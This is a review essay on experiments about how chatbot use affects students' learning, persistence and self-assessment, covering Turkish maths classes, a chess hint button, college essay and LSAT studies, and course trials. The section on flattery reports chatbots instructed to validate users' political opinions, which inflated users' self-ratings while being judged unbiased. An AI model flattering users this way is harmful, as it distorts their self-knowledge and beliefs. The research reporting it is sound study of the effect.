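The same review covers a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people judged information after talking to an AI. Their accuracy on new items right after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so fatigue or harder items could also explain the decline.

The longest-running evidence comes from a commercial learning platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions with mathematics problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study is observational and compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

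Time spent on a problem is sometimes used to measure persistence, but here it could fall for two reasons. One student might copy the chatbot's answer when she would have kept trying without it. Another might try alone, get stuck and give up after a minute. Only the second student has become less persistent, and to find out how many students are like her, researchers would need to see what students do when the chatbot is not available.

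## School mathematics and chess with AI, and what the learners believed

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with a chatbot and then took exams without it. After each exam, the researchers asked the students how much they thought they had learned and how well they thought they had done. They posted the paper in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

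### Four mathematics lessons

The students were in about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven. Each class had four 90-minute lessons, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each lesson, the teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. The students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

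The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others had laptops with a chat program called GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and would give a full solution to anyone who asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but was instructed to offer hints bit by bit and never the whole solution. Teachers had supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes for it to use. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the three groups should have been alike at the start.

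| How the class practised | Practice score | Exam score without help | How well students thought they did on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 | – |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 | Same as the textbook group |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 | Better than the textbook group |

The scores are out of 100, and the researchers adjusted them for differences such as earlier grades. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 5 points (17 percent) below the textbook group, an effect size of about 0.19. The margin of error is wide, with a plausible gap of about 1 to 10 points. A simple comparison of averages, which the researchers had committed to in advance, gives a gap of 3.5 points.

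GPT Tutor students scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but did no better or worse than that group on an exam with the same kinds of problem. Their average halved from practice to exam.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base did harm because students copied its answers. The most common request was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4 answered it correctly only 51 percent of the time. The researchers used these mistakes to check whether students were reading the solutions. A student who studied a solution with a faulty method should have gone wrong on the matching exam problem. Faulty methods lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Arithmetic errors, which students could have caught, lowered practice scores about as much as faulty methods did.

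Students also had a reason to copy, since practice scores counted towards their grades. A student who wanted marks that day would have used GPT Base differently from one who wanted to learn combinatorics.

Newer models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so copying their answers would now help more during practice. On problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the researchers estimate that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. The estimated loss on the matching exam problems was 3.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. We can't tell whether a chatbot that made no mistakes would have done as much harm, but there is no sign that it would have helped on the exam.

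### What the students thought they had learned

After the exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session on a five-point scale from "Nothing at all" to "A great deal", and how well they had done on the exam on a similar scale from "Very Poorly" to "Excellent". GPT Base students gave about the same ratings as the textbook group on both questions, although they had done worse on the exam. GPT Tutor students thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they had not.

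Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were too optimistic about the AI, but the evidence for GPT Base is weaker than this suggests. Students with better earlier grades tended both to score higher on the exam and to think they had done better, which gives a rough idea of how far ratings move with scores. On that basis, a loss of 5 points should lower students' ratings of their own performance by about 0.10, where 1 is the typical spread of ratings among otherwise similar students. The estimated fall was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction, so GPT Base students may have been unaware of their loss or fully aware of it.

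This check is only approximate, because students with good grades may think well of their work however a particular exam goes. But the ratings of learning don't support the idea that students were unaware either. They fell by 0.08, which is also within the margin of error, and we would expect a fall of about 0.04 based on earlier grades.

GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance 0.13 higher than the textbook group did, which means that at most about 5 more students in every 100 chose "Above Average" or better. The difference was statistically significant, but the calculation treated every answer as independent. Students in the same class share a teacher and a lesson, and most students answered the question more than once, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

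The pattern fits Bandura's theory, which predicts that learners take credit more readily for successes achieved with hints than for those achieved with direct answers. GPT Tutor students also found the practice more useful than the textbook group did. When the researchers asked how many minutes of exam time students would trade for AI help, GPT Tutor students offered nearly four more than the textbook group, and GPT Base students offered about two more.

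These questions are about the session just finished or how much the AI was worth, so none of them measures self-efficacy. The best time to measure it would have been between the practice, when GPT Tutor students scored 65 with help, and the exam, when they scored 32 without it. Instead, they answered the survey after the exam, when they had already tried the problems alone.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The experiment also covered only one school, when chatbots were new, and every exam came right after the practice.

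### A button that reveals the best move

Two of the same researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a longer experiment with chess players, reported in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer (2026), who discusses the paper in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised online at home for 12 weeks. The researchers paid each of them $10, with bonuses of up to $150.

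Everyone played against a chess program set to their own level. According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted players at critical positions that there was an optimal move but didn't reveal it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the move or showed the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of two versions, which were identical except that one had a button players could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

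Both groups therefore saw finished solutions, but only learners with the button could see them before trying to find the move themselves.

After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent. The gap was still there when the researchers tested them again some weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The lasting gap is stronger evidence of lost learning than the Turkish exams, because players had time to get used to playing without the button.

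Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players used the button to ask for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. Bandura recommended generous help at first and then less, the opposite of what these players chose. The button made them play better in training at first, but the other group improved and caught up.

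The loss came mainly from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking for help with very easy positions, or ones far too hard, made little difference.

Players with the button also completed 24 percent fewer training games, a measure of persistence over three months instead of a few minutes. Playing less may explain a good part of the gap in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24 percent fewer games would cut a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, and that drop is a little under half of the difference between the groups. The rest would have to come from learning less per game.

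In surveys, many players said that pressing the button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding, and Poulidis thinks this is why they played less. Vancouver's work on complacency suggests another possible reason: players who were winning more saw less need to practise. AI help can also reduce practice by slowing learners down. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a randomized trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI help worked through mathematics problems more slowly and attempted fewer, but answered more accurately.

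### "I want to think for myself"

The chess players knew that the button was bad for them. In follow-up interviews, one said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Another said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." Hamsa Bastani, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, compared the button to a jar of cookies from which people tell themselves they will take only one.

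The first player's remark is an outcome expectation, a belief about what pressing the button leads to. The belief was correct, but it didn't stop players from pressing. Pressing helped them immediately in a difficult position, and the harm came weeks later in a game against somebody else. Warning students that chatbots harm learning may therefore do little, at least for students who already believe it.

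We can't infer a player's self-efficacy for chess from either remark. The lower sense of accomplishment is more relevant, because it suggests that players didn't take credit for moves the program had found. But a player can feel little accomplishment after an assisted win and still be sure she can beat her next opponent.

The experiment does point to a different kind of self-efficacy, the belief that one can resist pressing the button, much like a smoker's confidence in getting through a party without a cigarette. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of players with the button, the largest group, chose training with no tips at all. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to be free of the temptation. If so, these players doubted that they could leave the button alone, although some may simply have enjoyed training more without tips.

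The button reduced learning less for players with stronger motivation, but even the most motivated learned less with it than without it. Knowledge at Wharton describes the more motivated players as learning chess for enjoyment, but Poulidis explains that motivation was measured by how many hours a week players had spent on chess before the study. Skill did not protect players from the loss in learning, and advanced players overused the button as much as beginners did.

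Everyone in the experiment received alerts and feedback, so it tested only the effect of the button, not of AI help in general. Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part and had no access to the platform. That comparison wasn't randomized, and the participants also had extra practice and a chance to earn money, so the AI may explain only part of the difference. In chess, a program can also identify the best move with near certainty. Glessmer suspects that AI might do less harm where it offers points to consider instead of a correct answer.

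### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with undergraduates. In spring 2025, the researchers randomly assigned each of 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. The students had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The others could use only ordinary resources such as Google, Wikipedia and the library's website.

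Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they came back to answer ten new questions and write another essay, again without help.

| Test without AI | AI forbidden | Gain for students allowed AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, 5 questions | 56.3% | +6.7 points | 0.27 |
| A week later, 10 questions | 49.5% | +5.1 points | 0.27 |

The gain was a third of a question per student on the first test and half a question on the second. The effect sizes match because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The effect size for the first test was 0.25 in the March 2026 version of the paper and slightly higher in the July revision.

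Some of the first gain may come from cheating. The researchers detected rule-breaking on the first test among about 5 percent of the students without AI, and the rate was nearly 13 percentage points higher among those allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for about a third of the gain. Cheating is a less likely explanation for the later result, which came from different questions in a separate session.

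The students allowed to use AI learned more than those without it but didn't feel that they knew more. On a scale from 0 to 10, students without AI rated their knowledge at 1.6 before studying and 4.8 afterwards, while their test scores rose by about 26 points. At that rate, the AI group's additional 6.7 points on the test should have come with a rating about 0.8 higher, but their rating was only 0.02 higher. Together with the Turkish results, this suggests that learners' ratings are a poor guide to small gains or losses from AI.

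Contractor and Reyes also asked students, after the second test, how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Both groups guessed they had scored about 37 percent, but the average was 51. Students without AI thought using it would have raised their score by 25 points, about five times the real effect. Students who were allowed to use AI estimated the gain at 3.8 points, close to the true figure.

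The researchers think students judge AI's effect accurately once they have tried it, but some of the difference could have other causes. About a third of the students allowed to use AI never did, so they had little reason to report a gain. Some of the others may have imagined having ChatGPT during the test, which would have helped far more than having it while studying.

A belief that AI raises scores is also an outcome expectation. The researchers' question about how much students knew is a little closer to self-efficacy, but it didn't measure how sure they were of answering any particular question. Students also rated how skilled or effective they had felt while studying, and the AI made almost no difference to the average (0.13 on a 10-point scale). Contractor and Reyes mention one experiment that reported self-efficacy, by Noy and Zhang, in which ChatGPT raised it by 0.20 standard deviations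 among knowledge workers, a result that was not statistically significant.

### What the AI did in the learner's place

The experiments differ most in whether the AI did the task the researchers later tested. In Turkey, students had to solve problems in the exam, and GPT Base had solved similar ones for them in practice. In chess, players had to find good moves, and the button had been showing them such moves. At Middlebury, the test measured what students knew about a topic, while the AI had done some of the writing.

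The students' accounts of how they spent their time support this explanation. Those allowed to use AI studied for as long as the others but spent 12 percent less time on writing and 10 percent more on reading and searching. The most common use of ChatGPT was to ask it to explain something, which appeared in the logs of 57 percent of the students allowed to use AI. An explanation can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question about carbon capture, but solving combinatorics problems takes practice.

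The students' essays provide another check, because there the AI sometimes did the task that students were later tested on. Contractor and Reyes sorted the students who used AI by whether they mostly had ChatGPT work with them (49 percent) or do the work for them (32 percent). The second group's first essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote alone, their advantage had shrunk to 0.02. Having ChatGPT do the work had neither harmed nor improved their own writing compared with students who had never had AI.

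The evidence that students learned more by working with the AI is weaker. On the second test, these students scored 0.29 standard deviations above the group without AI, and students who had the AI do the work scored 0.19 above that group. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the students chose how to use ChatGPT. The comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided which one students got.

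Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from studies where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Turkey, and the gains often came from studies that used it as a coach. The average is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because many of those experiments tested tools built for teaching.

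Age and ability may also matter. The Turkish students were in high school, while those at Middlebury were 20 on average and had strong academic records. The quarter of Middlebury students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing from AI (0.05 standard deviations). But many of the chess players were adults, all had chosen to join a club, and they still learned less with the button. In Turkey, the harm on the exam did not clearly depend on students' earlier grades. Age and ability are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

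Time is probably more important. The Middlebury students were in a laboratory with little else to do, so they used the time they saved to read. At home, a student who saves 20 minutes may stop working. This is one reason Contractor and Reyes say their results don't imply that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years to surface* reports that six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18 to 24 percent, took about two years to appear.

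That study did not assign AI at random. It compared students who had started using AI with others who hadn't yet, and relied on students to remember when they began. If some students turned to AI because they were already falling behind, the comparison would make AI look more harmful than it was. As with the mathematics platform data, the fact that students spent less time on homework doesn't show that they became less persistent.

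## Self-ratings after solving reasoning problems with AI

The students in Turkey and at Middlebury rated their learning on loose scales, so it is hard to tell how far off they were. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues instead asked people how many questions they had answered correctly and compared the guess with the true number. People who used ChatGPT scored higher than people without it, but they overestimated their scores. These experiments measured people's beliefs about a score they had achieved with help, not their self-efficacy or persistence.

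### Twenty questions with ChatGPT

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT open beside each one. They had to consult it at least once per question, and could ask for the answer or for help with the logic. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they guessed how many they had got right.

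On average, participants who used AI got about 13 problems right, roughly three more than people who had taken the same test earlier without AI. The participants who used AI guessed that they had gotten about 17 right.

ChatGPT alone scored even higher than the people using it. Some people accepted its wrong answers or rejected its right ones, and most did little checking. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, they rarely sent more than one message per question, and often just copied the question in and accepted the answer.

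The second experiment, with 452 people, had its own comparison group that worked without AI. It also offered a bonus to anyone who guessed their score correctly, in case people in the first experiment had guessed carelessly. The group with ChatGPT again did better and again overestimated its scores.

ChatGPT may not have caused all of the four-question error. People often overrate themselves on hard problems even without AI, and in the second experiment the weakest members of the unaided group overestimated their scores most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Part of this effect arises because someone who scores 2 out of 20 has far more room to overestimate than someone who scores 19.

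The pattern disappeared among people who used ChatGPT, with weak and strong scorers overestimating their scores by similar amounts. AI may have removed it partly by raising the lowest scores, which left less room for very large overestimates.

People who scored higher on an AI literacy scale were more confident in their answers but judged their results less accurately. Welsch told Aalto University that the researchers had expected the opposite. The scale seems to have relied on self-ratings, since the university describes these participants as people who considered themselves more AI literate. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores, so the finding doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

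### Two kinds of error

Subtracting the score of 13 from the guess of 17 gives an overestimate of four questions. A group's average error can be zero even when everyone guesses wrong, as when half the people guess six too many and half guess six too few.

People can estimate their total score correctly and still misjudge single questions, so Fernandes and colleagues also used the confidence ratings for each answer. They calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that people were always more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and 0.5 means that their ratings distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance.

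Suppose a student rates her confidence in three right answers at 90, 80 and 70, and in two wrong answers at 80 and 60. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in four pairs, the same rating in one and a lower rating in one. The tie counts as half, so her figure is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

The people in the LSAT experiments did poorly on this measure because they were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. For a student, this may matter more than misjudging her total score, because if she can't tell which of her answers are wrong, she doesn't know what to study next.

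### What the guess leaves out

The participants guessed how well they had done with ChatGPT, not how well they could do alone. In this invented example, two students each answer 20 questions with ChatGPT and 20 similar ones without it.

| | With ChatGPT: guess, score | Error | Alone: guess, score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 17, 13 | +4 | 11, 10 | +1 |
| Leo | 13, 13 | 0 | 14, 10 | +4 |

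Mia is as wrong about her score with ChatGPT as the average participant was because she trusted ChatGPT too much, but she has a realistic idea of her own ability. Leo knows exactly how well he did with ChatGPT and thinks he could do as well without it. An experiment that asked participants only to guess their scores with ChatGPT would make Mia look like the overconfident one.

The size of the error also depends on how good the AI is. If Mia copied her answers from a model that got 19 of the 20 questions right, her guess of 17 would be two too low, even though her opinion of herself had not changed. Current models reason much better than the one in these experiments, so the same people might now overestimate their scores less, or even underestimate them.

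Students' answers can be ambiguous even when researchers ask specifically about unaided work. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) asked students about their writing self-efficacy with and without access to AI. The two sets of answers differed more before the course introduced AI than afterwards, when they were very similar. Students may have started to count AI as part of their ability even when the question didn't mention it, and they may also have become more confident in their own writing. The researchers had not planned to test these explanations and could not distinguish between them from the survey.

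The same doubt applies to a study by Jue Feng of Yangzhou University in China. College students who used ChatGPT on a task requiring mathematical creativity reported higher self-efficacy than those who didn't, and found the task easier. Feng also saw signs that the ChatGPT users judged their own work less accurately. Feng did not assign students to the groups at random, and the higher self-efficacy may be a belief about solving such tasks with ChatGPT.

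### Searching the internet

A decade earlier, in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil had reported nine experiments on a similar question about search engines, whether looking things up makes people think they know more. Half of the participants searched online for the answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and the others were given the answers they would have found. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.

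These ratings are closer to self-efficacy than guesses about an aided score are, because people were judging how well they could do alone on a future task. Both groups had read the same information, which was unrelated to the new topics, so the searchers had no good reason to rate themselves higher. They did so even when their searches had found nothing useful. Fisher concluded that people mistake information they can access for knowledge they have.

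But Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that the researchers never asked people to give the explanations. Searching raised people's ratings, but we therefore don't know whether the higher ratings were wrong. If people usually underrate how well they can explain things, searching might even have made their ratings more accurate.

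Mattes and Pieschl did collect explanations, asking 166 people, mostly students and trainees, questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes. Each person answered some questions with the internet and some without, in their own words and within 15 minutes. Before and after writing, they rated how sure they were of giving a good answer, from 1 to 7. Two raters who didn't know which answers were written with internet access then scored the explanations from 0 to 7, and the researchers subtracted the score from the confidence rating.

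Before writing, people overestimated by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it (effect size 0.19). After writing, they overestimated by 0.55 and 0.25 points (effect size 0.16). Mattes and Pieschl call both differences significant (p = .031 and .035), but they used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about .06 and .07, just over the usual .05 threshold. A one-sided test is reasonable when earlier research predicts the direction, as it did here, but the evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests.

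People's overconfidence almost vanished when the researchers showed them the scoring scheme and told them to base their confidence on it. This lowered their confidence without improving their explanations, so some of the overconfidence came from not knowing what counted as a good answer. For example, someone may think "gas bubbles" explains the holes in cheese, while the rater wants to know where the gas comes from and why it stays trapped. A student judging an essay she wrote with a chatbot has the same problem, and a teacher can reduce it by showing her the marking criteria first.

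As in the LSAT experiments, people in this study who had access to help estimated how well they would do with it. The study did not test Fisher's more surprising claim that searching for information on one topic makes people think they can explain other topics better unaided.

Attempts to repeat Fisher's finding have had mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read them. In the last experiment, people who saw a list of search results with short previews, but did not search themselves, were as confident as those who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews make the explanation feel familiar when people read it. If so, chatbots may not have the same effect, since they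 usually answer without showing a page of previews, though a fluent answer could create a feeling of understanding in some other way.

In *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, Bittner and Storm (2021) confirmed that people who have just searched online are more likely to search again. They found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how much people think they know on their own.

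The study most relevant to learners also tested what people remembered. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021) report five experiments in which people who had searched for information did worse on a later test of it than people who had received it directly, even though the searchers were at least as confident that they would do well.

### Predicting a score without AI

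Researchers have since asked people who practised with a chatbot how well they expected to do without it. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 British adults practise fractions, as Liu and colleagues had done. After ten practice problems, participants predicted how many of six test problems they would solve without AI, then took the test. Bastani and colleagues had not asked participants for their expectations between the practice and the test.

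One group practised without AI, and the other four had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone asked for it. Two of these four groups also received a short message after each problem about how much of the work they had left to the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Another variation was a points system that gave 10 points for a correct answer reached without AI or with general guidance only, and 1 point if the person had asked for the full answer.

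| Group | Practice problems solved | Asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback messages | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

All groups slightly underestimated how they would do on the test, and their estimation errors did not differ significantly. People who practised with the assistant solved more problems during practice but did not conclude that they would solve more alone. This is the most direct evidence here about self-efficacy, and it does not support the idea that practising with AI inflates it.

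However, the experiment made it easy for participants to judge themselves. They knew in advance that the test would be without AI, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem. The group with only the assistant asked for the full answer to fewer than one problem in five, and about a third of the group never used the assistant. The group also had little to be overconfident about, because it scored only 3 points lower on the test than people who had practised without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. People who copy most of their answers might misjudge themselves badly with little effect on the group average.

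Fractions also differ from LSAT questions in a way Walsh noticed with his analogies. People usually know whether they can multiply two fractions, but a wrong answer to a reasoning question can look convincing, particularly beside a fluent explanation from ChatGPT.

The feedback messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. The messages did not noticeably improve people's predictions, so they probably worked by getting people to do more of the practice themselves rather than by correcting a mistaken view of their ability.

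Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, registered a field experiment on what students think of their own competence after receiving help. They planned to run it on 7 and 8 April 2026 with about 400 students in 22 class sections, assigning each section at random to work with AI, to work with other people, or to a control condition. The registration includes no results.

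The comparison with human collaboration is useful because help from a classmate also leaves a student unsure how much of the result is hers. If both kinds of help raise students' opinions of themselves equally, the cause is probably help in general. But with around 130 students in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or more, and assigning whole sections makes it even less sensitive. The effect of internet use in Mattes and Pieschl's study was about half that size.

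### Flattery

Chatbots could also raise people's opinion of themselves by agreeing with them. Rathje and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 people. Participants had short conversations with chatbots about divisive political subjects, such as gun control (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate whatever the person thought and others to challenge it. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

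*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports in its abstract that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. The effect seems to spread well beyond the subject of the conversation, since a few minutes of agreement about gun control gives people no reason to change their view of their intelligence.

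People also tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. Bandura thought that encouragement works only when the listener finds the speaker credible, and this result suggests that people find flattery from a machine credible. They may not believe a chatbot that praises their algebra, though, because the next test will show them whether the praise was accurate, while they can hold a political opinion indefinitely without meeting evidence against it.

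Rating oneself above average in intelligence is closer to self-esteem than to self-efficacy, because it concerns no particular task. The researchers did not test whether flattered people attempted harder problems or persisted longer. The flattering chatbots were also instructed to flatter, so the results may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

### Comparing oneself with an AI

People often judge their ability by comparing themselves with others. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, which applies this idea to journalism and communication students, explains that comparison with someone better can lower people's view of themselves if they dwell on the gap. A better performer can also show them what is possible. An AI that writes or calculates better than a student might discourage her.

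Reich and Teeny ran seven experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain, as Dolan reports in *Artificial confidence?* (2025). Everyone in an experiment saw the same joke, poem, drawing or story, but the researchers told some that an AI had made it and others that another participant had. Those who believed it came from an AI were more confident that they could make something better themselves. The effect was strongest among people who thought AI had little talent for that kind of work.

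This question comes close to measuring self-efficacy, because it is about what people could do on a particular task. The added confidence was unjustified. When people then wrote their own cartoon captions, those who had seen a caption labeled as AI work thought more highly of their own, but independent judges found their captions no better.

These experiments only compared the two labels with each other, so the gap could mean that the AI label raised people's confidence or that seeing a good joke by a fellow participant lowered it. It is also unclear whether the effect would persist if AI's reputation changed. When the work was a factual explanation of rain, people thought AI and human authors equally capable, and the label did not affect their confidence. In follow-up studies, their confidence also depended on whether the researchers had described the AI as having emotional depth. By the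 same logic, people who consider AI better than themselves at something should feel less capable after seeing its work. The experiments did not test that case, which is now the usual one in subjects such as mathematics.

Some evidence from people who used AI for writing is consistent with discouragement. Penn State reports an experiment in which self-efficacy was nearly 10 percent lower among people who used AI passively than among people who wrote by hand. It was still lower after everyone did a second task without AI. People who worked with the AI collaboratively showed no such drop. However, the passive users' sense of owning the text also fell by nearly 20 percent, so they may have felt less capable because they did little of the writing, as Bandura's rule about outside help would predict, rather than because they compared themselves with the AI.

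Comparison could also affect whether people want to try. Reich and Teeny's participants were more willing to write a story when they thought an AI had written the one they had just read. A student who believes AI writes better stories than she ever will might be less willing, even if she is sure she could learn to write.

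## Course trials that measured students' confidence

In most of the experiments on self-ratings, people used AI for a single session, but a student who uses it throughout a course has months to change her mind about what she can do. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one that could use AI for a whole semester and one that couldn't. The classes did about equally well in exams. The university announced in *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* that structured use of AI had improved students' confidence, but the researchers had only measured how students thought AI affected their confidence.

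### Two sections of the same course

The classes were two sections of an antitrust economics course, with the same instructor, slides, homework and exams. They met on the same days, one at 10 a.m. and the other at 1 p.m. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use generative AI if they disclosed it, and they spent half the first lecture learning how to brainstorm, revise and summarise with it. The 28 students in the morning section spent the same time on ways of studying without AI. Both sections took two midterm exams on paper, with no notes or devices.

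Among students with the same grade average, the AI section scored 3.7 points higher on the first midterm and 0.2 points lower on the second, and its final course grades were 0.7 points lower. All three differences could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out fairly large effects. The margin of error on the second midterm is about 5 points, so the result is compatible with a loss as big as the one among the Turkish students who used GPT Base.

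The AI section averaged 82 out of 100 on the questions that students answered electronically during lectures, against 59 for the other section. Rojas and colleagues interpret this as engagement, but students had to be in the room to earn these marks, and 68 percent of the AI section said they had attended all or almost all of the classes, compared with 45 percent of the other section. The AI section met at 1 p.m., which may be an easier time to get to class than the other section's 10 a.m. The afternoon students also got the same questions three hours later, and may have heard the answers from the morning students. On worksheets and on short questions after class, the two sections did not differ reliably.

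The researchers asked students to rate, from −10 to 10, how harmful or helpful generative AI was to their "confidence in the subject" in their other courses. At the end of the semester, the AI section gave higher ratings (p < .10). These ratings reflect a belief about what AI does, so they are closer to an outcome expectation than to self-efficacy. A student might give AI an 8 because she feels sure of her homework while using the chatbot, and still doubt that she could do it alone.

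The evidence for even this difference is weak. Students twice rated AI's effect on seven such things, including creativity and understanding of concepts. Two of the 14 comparisons had a p-value below .10, about as many as chance would produce. The AI section gave higher ratings on all seven items both times, but students who like AI tend to rate everything about it favourably. Rojas and colleagues also warn that students may speak better of AI when their instructor has encouraged them to use it.

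Two other answers come closer to showing what students thought of their own ability. By the end of the semester, students in the AI section were more likely to say they preferred their own answer to the AI's, though the difference was not significant. They also expected about the same course grades as the other section. That suggests AI had not made them feel more capable in economics, but course grades included homework they could do with AI, so their expectations weren't only about unaided work.

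The AI section reported slightly less work outside class, 4.6 hours a week compared with 5.1. Rojas and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, since students got similar results with less effort. Vancouver's experiments suggest that students may instead have studied less because they felt better prepared. Nobody measured how long students kept working on a hard problem, so the difference in hours is weak evidence about persistence.

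### What a comparison of two classes leaves open

In the instructor's experience, the morning section usually did slightly better. Rojas and colleagues therefore let the afternoon section use AI, so that its usual disadvantage would make a benefit harder to find. But this time the afternoon students started with a slightly higher grade average (3.25 against 3.11), and only a quarter of them had transferred from another college, compared with half of the morning section. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but could not adjust for any they had not recorded.

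Other differences between the two classes could have produced the results. For example, the AI section rated the instructor as better prepared and better at using class time. The instructor gave every lecture to the morning section first, so the afternoon section always got a more practised version. A few talkative students can also change how a whole class behaves for a semester. The statistical tests treat the 57 students as independent cases, but the researchers compared only one class of each kind, so they cannot tell how much the two classes would have differed without AI.

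To separate the effect of AI from such accidents, researchers need to assign many classes at random, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey. They also need a clear difference in AI use. Students in both Massachusetts sections could use a chatbot at home, and Rojas and colleagues think both sections probably used AI for homework. The study therefore compared allowing AI, with guidance, to a ban that the instructor could enforce only in class.

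### Learning to program with ChatGPT

Li, Liu and Dong (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence-supported programming education*, asked students what they believed they could do. The participants were 55 Chinese undergraduates training in physics education. All had taken a basic Python course, but none had used Turtle, a Python drawing library. The researchers divided them into two groups with similar scores on a Python test. For two hours, 27 students taught themselves Turtle with ChatGPT, running on the now old GPT-3.5, and 28 did so with other internet resources.

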